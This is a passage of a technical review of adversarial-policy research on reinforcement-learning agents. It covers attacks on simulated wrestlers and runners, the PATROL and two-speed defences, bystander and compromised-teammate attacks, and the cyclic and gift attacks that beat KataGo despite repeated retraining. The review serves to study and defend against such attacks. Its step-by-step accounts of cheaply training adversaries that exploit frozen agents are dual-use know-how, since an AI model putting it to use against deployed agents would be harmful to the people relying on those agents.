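Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the attack in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). Their attacker can play unlimited games against the agent but can't inspect the agent's network. The agent's policy stays fixed, which the researchers consider realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

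Freezing the agent turns the game into an ordinary learning problem for the attacker. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the opponent takes action $b$, the next state has probability

$$T_\pi(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

A standard algorithm such as PPO can then search for the opponent's best response. This attacker trains against a fixed policy, whereas the learners in competitive training face opponents that are also changing.

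Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained by self-play in simulated contact games. Those agents had trained for 680 to 1360 million time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the agent it faced, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the game between a runner and a blocker described at the start of the report, the ordinary blocker from self-play won 47% of games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out called Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper never stood up either.

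The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One agent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other agents the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary also did poorly when both players had four-legged "ant" bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the ant having fewer joint positions that can influence what the agent observes, 15 compared with the humanoid's 24. That is plausible, but an ant is also harder to topple than a humanoid.

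### A blinded runner wins

To find out how an adversarial blocker could win while lying on the ground, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

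Blinding the runner isn't a usable defence, because it raised the ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. The adversary beats the runner that can see, the blinded runner beats the adversary, and the ordinary blocker beats the blinded runner, so the results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. A developer who tests an agent only against increasingly skilled opponents could easily miss this kind of weakness.

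The adversary didn't succeed just by behaving strangely. In You Shall Not Pass, opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. The runner could cope with most odd behaviour, but the adversary learned through training to find the particular positions that made the runner fail.

### Retraining the agent against its adversary

The obvious defence is to keep training the runner against the adversary. When Gleave and colleagues did this, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. However, the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker, which no longer appeared in its training.

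Gleave and colleagues then trained another runner against either the adversary or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random in each episode. This runner resisted the adversary about as well as the one trained only against the adversary, and it lost much less of its skill against the ordinary blocker. The ordinary blocker won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% against the original runner. They suspect that the original runner relied on cues that are useful against normal opponents but easy to manipulate, and that a runner does worse against normal opponents when it stops using them.

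Finally, they froze both retrained runners and trained a new adversary against each. These new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had before the defence, and they also beat the original runner.

The new adversaries used a different tactic, though. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining had stopped the runner from getting confused, and that more rounds might protect it against a range of adversaries. But they tested only one round in one game, and it did not improve the runner's win rate against a new attacker.

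### Retraining against a stronger attack

A better attack might make a better training partner. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues started from the fact that many games are not exactly zero-sum. A draw may cost both players a point, for example, or a player may earn reward for collecting resources. An adversary that maximises only its own reward can then do well without doing the agent much harm. Their adversary instead maximises

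$$J_{\text{adversary}} - J_{\text{agent}},$$

the difference between the two players' expected returns. In a zero-sum game this makes no difference, because $J_{\text{agent}} = -J_{\text{adversary}}$. The attacker does need to know the agent's reward at each step, which Guo and colleagues consider realistic because players can usually see the score.

The change mattered most in StarCraft II, which gives many intermediate rewards. The new adversary won 98% of games there, compared with 31% for the earlier attack. In ant sumo, a player that falls out of the ring before any contact gets a draw, and the adversary learned to exploit this rule by jumping out.

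Guo and colleagues retrained agents on a mix of games against adversaries and against normal opponents. The table shows how often each agent won or drew against the stronger adversary.

| Game | Before retraining | Retrained against the earlier attack | Retrained against the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 14% | 35% | 68% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 53% | 71% | 90% |
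| Sumo, ants | 86% | 91% | 98% |
| StarCraft II | 2% | 4% | 89% |

In StarCraft II, the agent retrained against the earlier attack won or drew 87% of games against that attack but only 4% against the stronger one. A developer who knew only the earlier attack would have thought the agent was safe. Agents retrained against the stronger attack also resisted the weaker one. Their win rate against ordinary opponents hardly changed in You Shall Not Pass (60% before retraining and 59% after) and rose from 46% to 83% in StarCraft II.

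The ant scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because they count a draw as a success for the agent even though the adversary was trying to force a draw. A more serious objection, which applies to the whole table, is that the paper's main experiments test the retrained agents only against adversaries that already existed, not against new ones trained to beat the finished agents. The 2019 experiment had shown that an agent can withstand existing adversaries and still lose to new ones.

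### PATROL: searching for an equilibrium

Several of the same researchers made that objection two years later in *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They argue that an attacker can easily get around retraining by attacking again, and that repeating the retraining doesn't solve the problem.

They show that repeated retraining leads to an endless cycle in matching pennies, a two-player coin game, much as it did for the robot that leaned into a north or south wind. They also ran ten rounds of retraining on You Shall Not Pass, Pong, StarCraft II and a simple numerical game, and it didn't settle in any of the four.

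Researchers who train agents to defend computer networks have faced the same two problems. According to *PoolFlip* (2025), defenders trained against one fixed attacker typically failed against others, and training against one attacker after another can cause abrupt changes of strategy. The project used a version of PSRO, the method that stores old policies and trains against mixtures of them.

PATROL aims for a Nash equilibrium from the start. It assumes a two-player zero-sum Markov game in which both players act at the same time. If $\pi^*$ and $\nu^*$ are the agent's and the opponent's equilibrium policies, then for all other policies $\pi$ and $\nu$

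$$J(\pi, \nu^*) \;\le\; J(\pi^*, \nu^*) \;\le\; J(\pi^*, \nu).$$

The right-hand half is the protection. Whatever policy $\nu$ an attacker trains, the agent's expected return can't fall below $J(\pi^*, \nu^*)$.

The algorithm searches for such a pair as follows:

1. The program creates $K$ pairs of policies, each with one agent and one opponent.
2. For each agent it finds the most harmful opponent in the pool, and for each opponent it finds the agent that does best against it.
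3. PPO trains each policy for a while against the rival found in step 2. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.
4. At the end, every agent plays every opponent, and the program keeps the strongest policy on each side.

For a pair $(\pi, \nu)$, training tries to close the gap

$$E = \max_i J(\pi_i, \nu) - \min_j J(\pi, \nu_j),$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the policies in the pool. If they ran over all possible policies, a gap of zero would mean that the pair was an equilibrium.

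If the learning rate is suitably bounded and the return function is smooth, the main theorem shows that the final pair satisfies the equilibrium inequalities to within $\varepsilon$, the error of the network that estimates the return. This error shrinks as the program collects more episodes. In theory, the guarantee holds against every possible opponent.

The last step of the proof assumes that $K$ is large enough for the pool to contain the true best response to each final policy, a condition missing from the theorem. The experiments used $K = 2$. If every policy in a pool for rock-paper-scissors played rock, the gap would be zero even though paper beats them all. PPO would soon discover paper in such a simple game, but a tactic that PPO can't discover never enters the pool, so the gap doesn't account for it. Guo and colleagues compared $K = 1$, 2 and 3 and found little difference between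 2 and 3, but they measured win rates against a self-play opponent, not a worst-case opponent.

The proof also uses an inequality that holds if the return is concave in the agent's policy and convex in the opponent's, but the theorem is supposed to cover games without this property.

One of the paper's own test games shows what can go wrong. One player picks $x$ to minimise

$$f(x, y) = x^3 - 9x^2 - 2x^3y^2$$

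and the other picks $y$ to maximise it, both between −50 and 50. PATROL converged to $x = 6$, $y = 0$, which the paper lists as the equilibrium, with a score of −108. But if the minimising player moves to $x = -50$ while $y$ stays at 0, the score drops to −147,500. The point is an equilibrium only with respect to small changes, and an attacker isn't limited to small changes.

PATROL's experimental results were stronger than its theoretical ones. It reached the listed equilibrium in all seven small test games, including $x^2y^2 - xy$, where ordinary and extra-gradient updates get stuck. Self-play and fictitious play usually did not converge.

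The researchers then trained agents for both roles in six larger games: the four contact games, Pong and StarCraft II. They froze each agent and trained fresh adversaries against it, for up to 30 million steps in the contact games. The 2021 experiments lacked this test. The researchers used the original attack with PPO and a second attack that also rewarded the adversary for changing the agent's actions. Adversaries from both attacks won less often against PATROL's agents than against agents from three kinds of self-play, although the difference was hard to see in ant sumo. The increase in training time was moderate, from 24 hours to 41.5 for You Shall Not Pass.

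The fresh adversaries also won less often, on average, than the opponent that PATROL had trained alongside the agent. Guo and colleagues read this as confirmation of the guarantee, but it also shows that the attacks were weak. A best response would do at least as well as the opponent from training, so these adversaries were not best responses, and the agents' true worst case remains unknown.

Even at a perfect equilibrium, an agent might not win often. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's policy for one of the two roles won only 24% of games against PATROL's policy for the other. Under the theorem, an attacker can't make an agent do much worse than it would at the equilibrium, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee any particular win rate. The theorem also doesn't cover turn-based games such as Go and poker, or games with more than two players.

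### Attackers with partial control

An attacker may not control the opponent completely. Someone who hijacks a drone, for example, might have to fight its original software for control. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, model this by letting the opponent follow its normal policy $\hat\nu$ most of the time and the attacker's policy $\nu$ with probability $\epsilon$ at each step:

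$$\nu_{\text{mix}}(b \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\nu(b \mid s) + \epsilon\,\nu(b \mid s).$$

At $\epsilon = 1$, this is the attack by Gleave and colleagues. The formula is the same as in the PR-MDP, except that the adversary sometimes takes over another player's actions instead of the agent's.

A small $\epsilon$ limits the damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attack can change the agent's expected return by at most

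$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound is very loose for long games. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the return can never exceed 100, and the bound reaches 100 at $\epsilon = 0.005$, so it rules out no outcome for an attacker with more control than that. An attacker with partial control can win while looking fairly normal. In RoboSumo, a wrestling game between many-legged robots, Liu and colleagues found an attack with $\epsilon = 0.2$ that won as often as one with full control but changed the states the agent encountered much less. An operator watching for opponents that lie on the ground would be less likely to notice it.

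Liu and colleagues point out that defending the agent only requires the policy with the best worst case, not a full equilibrium in which the adversary's policy is also hard to exploit. In their first algorithm, the adversary learns a full best response before each small update to the agent, a schedule that Zhang, Hu and Başar proved works for linear systems.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the small step matters. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The adversary's best response is paper, which wins an average of 0.3 points per game. If the agent then switched to its best response, it would play only scissors and lose every game once the adversary switched to rock. If it instead moves 0.05 of probability from rock to scissors, the most the adversary can win falls to an average of 0.2 points per game. Two more such steps reduce this to 0.05,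 where it stays unless the agent takes smaller steps. In the researchers' test on this game, four schedules without such a separation failed to reach low exploitability, while the schedule with it came close to zero.

Let $W(\pi)$ be the agent's return against the worst attacker with the given $\epsilon$. The theorem states that after $T$ rounds, the agent's successive policies satisfy

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} W(\pi_t) \;\ge\; \max_\pi W(\pi) - \delta,$$

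where $T$ grows in proportion to $1/\delta^2$ and polynomially with the number of states and actions. Unlike PATROL's theorem, it doesn't depend on what a pool contains.

Finding a complete best response in every round takes a lot of computation, so a second algorithm has each side take a single step per round, with a much larger step size for the adversary. The proof sets the adversary's step size in proportion to $\delta^4$ and the agent's in proportion to $\delta^8$. Halving the error $\delta$ therefore means making the agent's steps 256 times smaller. This is impractical for training a robot, so the second result is best read as a reason to let the adversary learn faster than the agent.

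Both results assume that each policy is a table listing the probability of every action in every state, and that gradients can be calculated exactly. They also require, roughly, that episodes sometimes start in every state that the players' best responses lead to. Otherwise training might never correct a mistake in a state that the current policies rarely visit. The guarantee applies to the average over all the policies from training, so the last policy could be worse. Liu and colleagues expect that known techniques would extend the proof to the last policy and to estimated gradients.

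In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, a program can calculate the adversary's best response exactly. Training with exact best responses led to the lowest exploitability, and training with a large enough difference in step size came close. RoboSumo is too complex for exact calculation, so the researchers froze the finished agents and trained new attackers against them with PPO at $\epsilon = 0.3$, 0.7 and 1. The attackers did worse against agents trained with the two-speed method than against agents trained with equal speeds, self-play or fictitious play.

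### When the best response is only approximate

Neither proof covers the neural networks in the larger experiments. For those networks, the remaining guarantee depends on how close the adversary comes to a best response, because a weaker adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

The runner in You Shall Not Pass shows how loose that bound can be. Against a fixed runner, ordinary PPO quickly trained a far more successful blocker than hundreds of millions of steps of self-play had produced.

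Tests with fresh adversaries have the same limitation, and the adversaries normally used are probably too weak. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), Casper, Killian and colleagues let adversaries in a simulated football game observe the activations inside the agent's network. These adversaries did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary ones did after 50 million, and eventually scored higher. The evaluations of PATROL and the two-speed method used attackers without such access. They are evidence that both methods make agents harder to beat than self-play does, but they can't confirm a worst-case guarantee.

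### Attacks by a third party

Both defences assume that the attacker controls the agent's only opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead have the attacker control bystanders, such as neutral soldiers near a battle or extra cars on a road. These bystanders have no part in the agent's task and influence the agent only through the shared environment.

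A bystander may not know the agent's reward, so the researchers built the adversaries' reward from common ways an agent can fail, such as being damaged or delayed in its task. The adversaries also see only part of the scene, so a recurrent network learns from the outcomes of whole episodes to estimate how much each step contributed to the agent's failure.

The table shows how often agents succeeded in small StarCraft II battles and driving simulations.

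| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

In both driving tasks, the attacker controlled three of the cars on the road. That much influence makes those results less surprising than they first appear.

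On one StarCraft map (the paper's text and table name different maps), retraining against three fixed adversaries raised the agents' success rate under attack from 0% to 80%. Without an attack, their success rate fell from 95% to 35%. The agents had apparently adapted so closely to the adversaries that they usually failed at the original task, much like the runner that got worse against the ordinary blocker.

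PATROL did better at first. In the battle between two marines, an agent trained with it won 82% of games under attack and 98% without an attack. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, the agent's win rate under attack fell to 38%, still far above the undefended agent's 4%. But PATROL's training benefited from knowledge of the attacker, and a developer usually can't know how many adversaries there will be.

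PATROL's theorem doesn't cover this case because its inequality compares only the policies of two players and assumes fixed rules for how the environment responds to them. If a bystander changes its behaviour, those rules change, and the earlier lower bound on the return no longer applies.

The agent's safety at equilibrium also depends on the game being zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can hurt the agent only by helping itself. At equilibrium it can't help itself any further, so it can't do the agent any more harm. On a real road, an equilibrium among ordinary drivers would rely on their having good reasons not to brake suddenly in front of the agent, but an attacker willing to damage its own car doesn't have those reasons.

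A developer could make the game two-player again by treating the opponent and all the bystanders as a single adversary whose only aim is to make the agent fail. The agent would then need to train in that larger game, with the right number of bystanders. The agent's guaranteed return might also be very low, since enough hostile cars can block any road.

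## Why did the defence fail for superhuman Go programs?

The simulated runners and wrestlers that lost to adversarial policies weren't especially good at their games. The board game Go is a good test of whether far more skilled agents are harder to trick. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences on Go programs, and new adversaries beat all of them.

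### Why Go should favour the defender

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A group of connected stones survives as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty.

The best programs play far above human level. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the open-source program KataGo by two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. He also had five hours to think in the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Most observers had expected him to lose even with these advantages.

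The attacker's options are limited because it can only make legal moves. Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium policy would be safe against every opponent. In principle, a program shouldn't have to lose ordinary playing strength to become robust, whereas image classifiers often lose accuracy. The defenders also knew which attack to prepare for, and human players can understand that attack and explain to a beginner how to stop it.

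### The cyclic attack

KataGo learned mainly by self-play. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and how likely each player is to win. Before moving, the program runs a tree search, which tries out sequences of promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in visits, and each visit examines roughly one more position. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move.

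Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network during search to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, training started against older versions and moved to stronger ones with more search.

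The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked premature passes and trained another adversary, which discovered the cyclic attack:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
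3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties.
4. KataGo fails to see the danger in time, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

A human in KataGo's place could simply capture the small group inside before the ring ran out of liberties.

The new adversary won all 1048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97% of games against the standard program at 4096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

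The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is the same kind of cycle as with the blinded runner. The attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out by hand.

### Self-play from attack positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began adding the attack to its training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from positions he had written by hand, based on the adversary's strategy. Online players later found other dangerous rings of stones, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

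Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. KataGo plays both sides, so there is no second learner to look for a way around the fix, as there would be in competitive training. The method still stopped the known attack. According to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network, even without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2000 games.

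The defence failed against new adversaries. Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning the original adversary raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. The table shows how often adversaries beat successive KataGo networks at different amounts of search. The results for the undefended network and for May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues.

| KataGo network | Adversary | 512 visits | 4096 visits | 65,536 visits |
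|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | original cyclic | – | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic | – | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | further fine-tuned cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| December 2023 | gift attack | 91% | – | – |
| May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |

The gift attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids moves that would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return. Superko forbids that capture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, and even though the gift would be pointless without the rule.

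The researchers found this attack by training from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. Training the new adversary, including that early version, took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. More search largely protects KataGo from the gift attack because the mistake shows up within a few moves.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older cyclic adversary against the May network, using the equivalent of 293 days on a single V100 GPU, under 1% of the compute used to train the network. The resulting adversary is in the last row of the table. Its win rate was still rising when they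 stopped training.

### Nine rounds against a live adversary

A list of attack positions is always one step behind. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried competitive training proper, with an adversary that kept adapting to the defence. They started with the undefended 2022 network as the agent and the original cyclic adversary as its opponent. Each round had two stages:

1. The agent trained until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
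2. The agent stayed frozen while the adversary trained against it, until the adversary won most games at a chosen amount of search or ran out of compute.

The self-play games were meant to preserve the agent's ordinary skill. The agent learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so the 18% of games played against the adversary supplied about 10% of the training data. In preliminary tests, a share of at least 20% often made the agent much weaker at normal Go, while a share of 5% or less made it learn the defence more slowly.

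Within each round, the agent quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversary was playing a strategy that amateurs can beat. The final agent also beat all the earlier adversaries. Forgetting wasn't a problem, probably because the pool of recent games used for training was large enough to include games from every earlier round. The researchers hadn't planned this, but the pool partly served as a stored population of opponents.

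They then trained a ninth adversary against the final agent. They also trained two adversaries that had never played against any of the intermediate agents, because an outside attacker wouldn't have access to those. The table shows how often each one beat the final agent.

| Adversary | 512 visits | 4096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| "Atari", from an early non-cyclic version | 81% | 4% | – |
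| "Stall", from the original cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% | – |

All three adversaries still used rings. The atari adversary, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, leaves many of its stones open to capture. It also lures the agent into building a large ring that includes "bamboo joints", two pairs of stones with a gap between them, which are normally almost impossible to cut apart. When the adversary threatens to cut a joint, the agent fills the gap and uses up the ring's last liberty. The agent could have saved the ring by capturing any of several exposed stones.

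The stall adversary starts by passing for several moves. When the adversary plays black, the agent could win immediately by passing too, but one of KataGo's settings prevents this. Changing that setting stops the attack from working as black. Tseng and colleagues think that training with the changed setting would have produced another cyclic attack instead, which seems likely given the rest of their results.

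### What the defence gained and what it cost

The nine rounds made the agent harder to beat when it searched deeply. The original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4096 visits, whereas the best adversary against the final agent won 59%. The two separately trained adversaries won almost no games at that number of visits. Both had stopped improving, but longer training might still have worked, because the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that beat deep search.

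The gain is hard to see with less search. After about 500 GPU-days of training, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network.

The final agent also became worse at ordinary Go, although in theory an agent can become more robust without losing ordinary strength. When both sides used 4096 visits, it lost 66% of games to the network it had started from. Some of this decline may have come from the experiment's simplified training, which left out several of KataGo's usual features, such as handicap games.

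Tseng and colleagues say that the atari adversary used less than 5% of the agent's training compute, and the ninth adversary 26%. These percentages make the attacks look cheaper than they were in one respect, because most of the agent's compute went into learning Go in the first place:

| Item | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Original KataGo network | 21,681 |
| Original cyclic adversary | 2,223 |
| Training the agent over nine rounds | 282 |
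| Training the first eight adversaries in the series | 4,109 |
| **Total for the final agent** | **about 28,300** |
| Atari adversary | 1,401 |
| Ninth adversary, including all its predecessors | 7,337 |

The attacker had an advantage in compute, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest. Training the defence, excluding the original network, took about 6,600 GPU-days. Training the atari adversary took about a fifth of that, rather than a twentieth. Training the ninth adversary and its predecessors took slightly more compute than training the defence, although an attacker who already had the eighth adversary would have needed only another 1,005 GPU-days.

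Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the agent. The researchers had to cut some rounds short, and the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries were weak even against agents that used only 16 visits. The agent therefore spent several later rounds learning to beat weak opponents. The schedules with proven guarantees rely on a near-optimal adversary in every round.

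### Three measures of robustness

A win rate depends on how hard the attacker tried and how long the agent searched, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three measures that they think could also apply outside Go.

An agent isn't human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at some moment in a game, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. An observer who knows everything picks the moment, and so can choose the agent's worst mistakes, but the person doesn't have the benefit of hindsight. All the defended Go programs fail this test, because an amateur could take over during an attack and capture the group inside the ring, or decline to give away the two stones.

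Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For an agent with policy $\pi$ and a fixed amount of search, it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_\nu \big\{ C(\nu) : \Pr(\nu \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1 - p \big\},$$

where $C(\nu)$ is the compute needed to train adversary $\nu$, which may use no more compute per move than the agent. The atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits after 1,401 GPU-days, so at $p = 0.19$ the final agent's robustness is at most 1,401 GPU-days. A cheaper attack may exist, so experiments can only give an upper limit. At $p = 0.5$, the agent's own training cost is also an upper limit, because a copy of the agent would win half the games. If the attacker can steal the agent's weights, the cost at that level drops to zero.

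Inference-compute robustness is how quickly an agent's results improve as it searches more. The researchers' baseline was how quickly an agent's win rate rises against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The final agent did well on this measure against the atari adversary, whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the agent's search rose from 512 to 4096 visits. Against the ninth adversary, 16 times as much search only cut the adversary's win rate from 59% to 42%. None of the defended agents improved as fast against its strongest adversary as against its own copy.

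This last measure matters most for agents that have time to wait. A Go program can spend longer on a difficult move, but a controller that has to adjust an aircraft 25 times a second can't do much searching.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack use, or probably use, convolutional neural networks. Each layer of such a network mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested that KataGo might have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. For example, a method that counts liberties by moving from stone to stone would stop at the end of a line, but in a ring it could go round and count the same liberties again, so the ring would look safer than it is.

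Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the convolutional part of the network with a vision transformer, in which every layer can directly relate distant parts of the board. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than KataGo, but they estimated that it played at about the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

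At 512 visits, the new transformer program lost 2.5% of games to the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it and is so weak at normal Go that it should have lost every game. A fine-tuned adversary won 78% of games even at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning alone took about 410 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the compute used to train the transformer.

The experiment shows that the weakness can arise without convolution. Architecture could still matter, because the transformer kept KataGo's input features, output layers and training method, and a deeper transformer might have done better.

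A later result suggests that architecture does matter to some extent. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, in 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%.

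That is a large improvement, but the mixed network still lost almost a quarter of the games to an old adversary that had never trained against it. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the network. KataGo's own defences had done better than this against the original adversary and then failed against its successors.

### Why learning one ring doesn't help with the next

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play the most likely cause. In self-play, a program faces only an opponent with the same strength and blind spots. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither learns to defend one, and both can end up judging groups in a way that works only for the positions they normally reach.

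This probably explains how the weakness arose, but self-play can't be the only cause. Ju and colleagues trained both of their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from ring positions. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples seems to be enough to cause the weakness.

It is harder to explain why the weakness survived once the agent had seen many examples. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries changed the size and position of the ring and what was inside it. For instance, the second adversary built a very large group inside the ring, while the ninth settled on a small diamond. The agent had to learn each variant more or less separately, whereas a human who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all.

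In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu blames rules of thumb that are nearly always right. One concerns eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to an eye, the eye is usually false and won't save the group. But in a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. People also find this confusing at first, but they learn it from a few examples. A network seems to need examples of nearly every combination of ring size, liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups, and there are enormously many of these.

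On this view, nine rounds were far too few. They could also have been more varied. Each adversary started from the one before it, so once one attack worked, training didn't push it to find another. The adversary that found the gift attack started from a different, early version. But the atari adversary started from the same version and still ended up with a ring, so a new starting point doesn't guarantee a new kind of attack.

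Tseng and colleagues see some hope in how little compute the agent needed to learn to resist each fixed attack. If training against enough attacks would eventually cover them all, the main obstacle is the compute needed to find them. Each adversary in their experiment took about 570 GPU-days on average, so a thousand attacks would take about 26 times the compute used to train the original KataGo network. They suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute, or using population methods such as PSRO. Another option is to keep updating the agent while attackers are trying to learn its weaknesses, so that the attackers no longer have a fixed target. Tseng and colleagues tested none of these ideas.

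Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying research problem is still unsolved. In 2026, KataGo adopted a transformer-based design, and the analysis service AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports much stronger play with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against these networks. The earlier transformer also lost to a cyclic attack, so the new networks' greater strength alone is little reason to expect them to resist one.

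## Does it protect teams when a teammate or message is hostile?

In a cooperative team, an attacker may control one of an agent's own teammates, or the messages that teammates exchange, rather than attack from outside as opponents and bystanders do. The agents share one reward, and each usually sees only part of the scene, so they learn to rely on one another. For example, a robot may leave a doorway unguarded because a teammate always covers it. An attacker who controls that teammate can expose the doorway just by moving the teammate away, without having to find the doorway and fight through it as an outside opponent would.

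Standard training does little to prepare a team for a hostile teammate or message. The 2025 paper *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that policies tuned for cooperation in ideal simulations often fail to stay robust under real-world uncertainty.

### What one compromised teammate can do

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), took over one member of a trained team and kept the other members' policies fixed. The attacker could change only that member's actions. In one version it had access to every policy and the reward, and in another it had to infer them from observing the team play. Their strongest attack changed an action only when the member's policy strongly favored one option, on the theory that the choice matters at those moments. It cut the team's reward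 by 33% to 89.6%, depending on the task.

The largest drop came in StarCraft II, where three marines fought three others. The team normally won 95.5% of battles. When the attacker changed the compromised marine's actions at a quarter of the time steps, the win rate fell to between 13.5% and 52.8%, depending on the attack. It fell to zero when the attacker changed them at every time step. But the team would probably lose most battles even if the compromised marine did nothing, because two marines would be fighting three. The experiments did not test this.

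A navigation task gives better evidence that the harm spreads. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, and without an attack they covered 1.61 on average. If the attack had removed only one agent's equal share, the average would have fallen to about 1.07, but under full attack it fell to between 0.49 and 0.69. In one episode, the compromised agent left a landmark just before a teammate reached another, and the teammate spent the rest of the episode standing between two empty landmarks. Liu and colleagues did not test a defence against the attack.

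### Planting adversaries in the team

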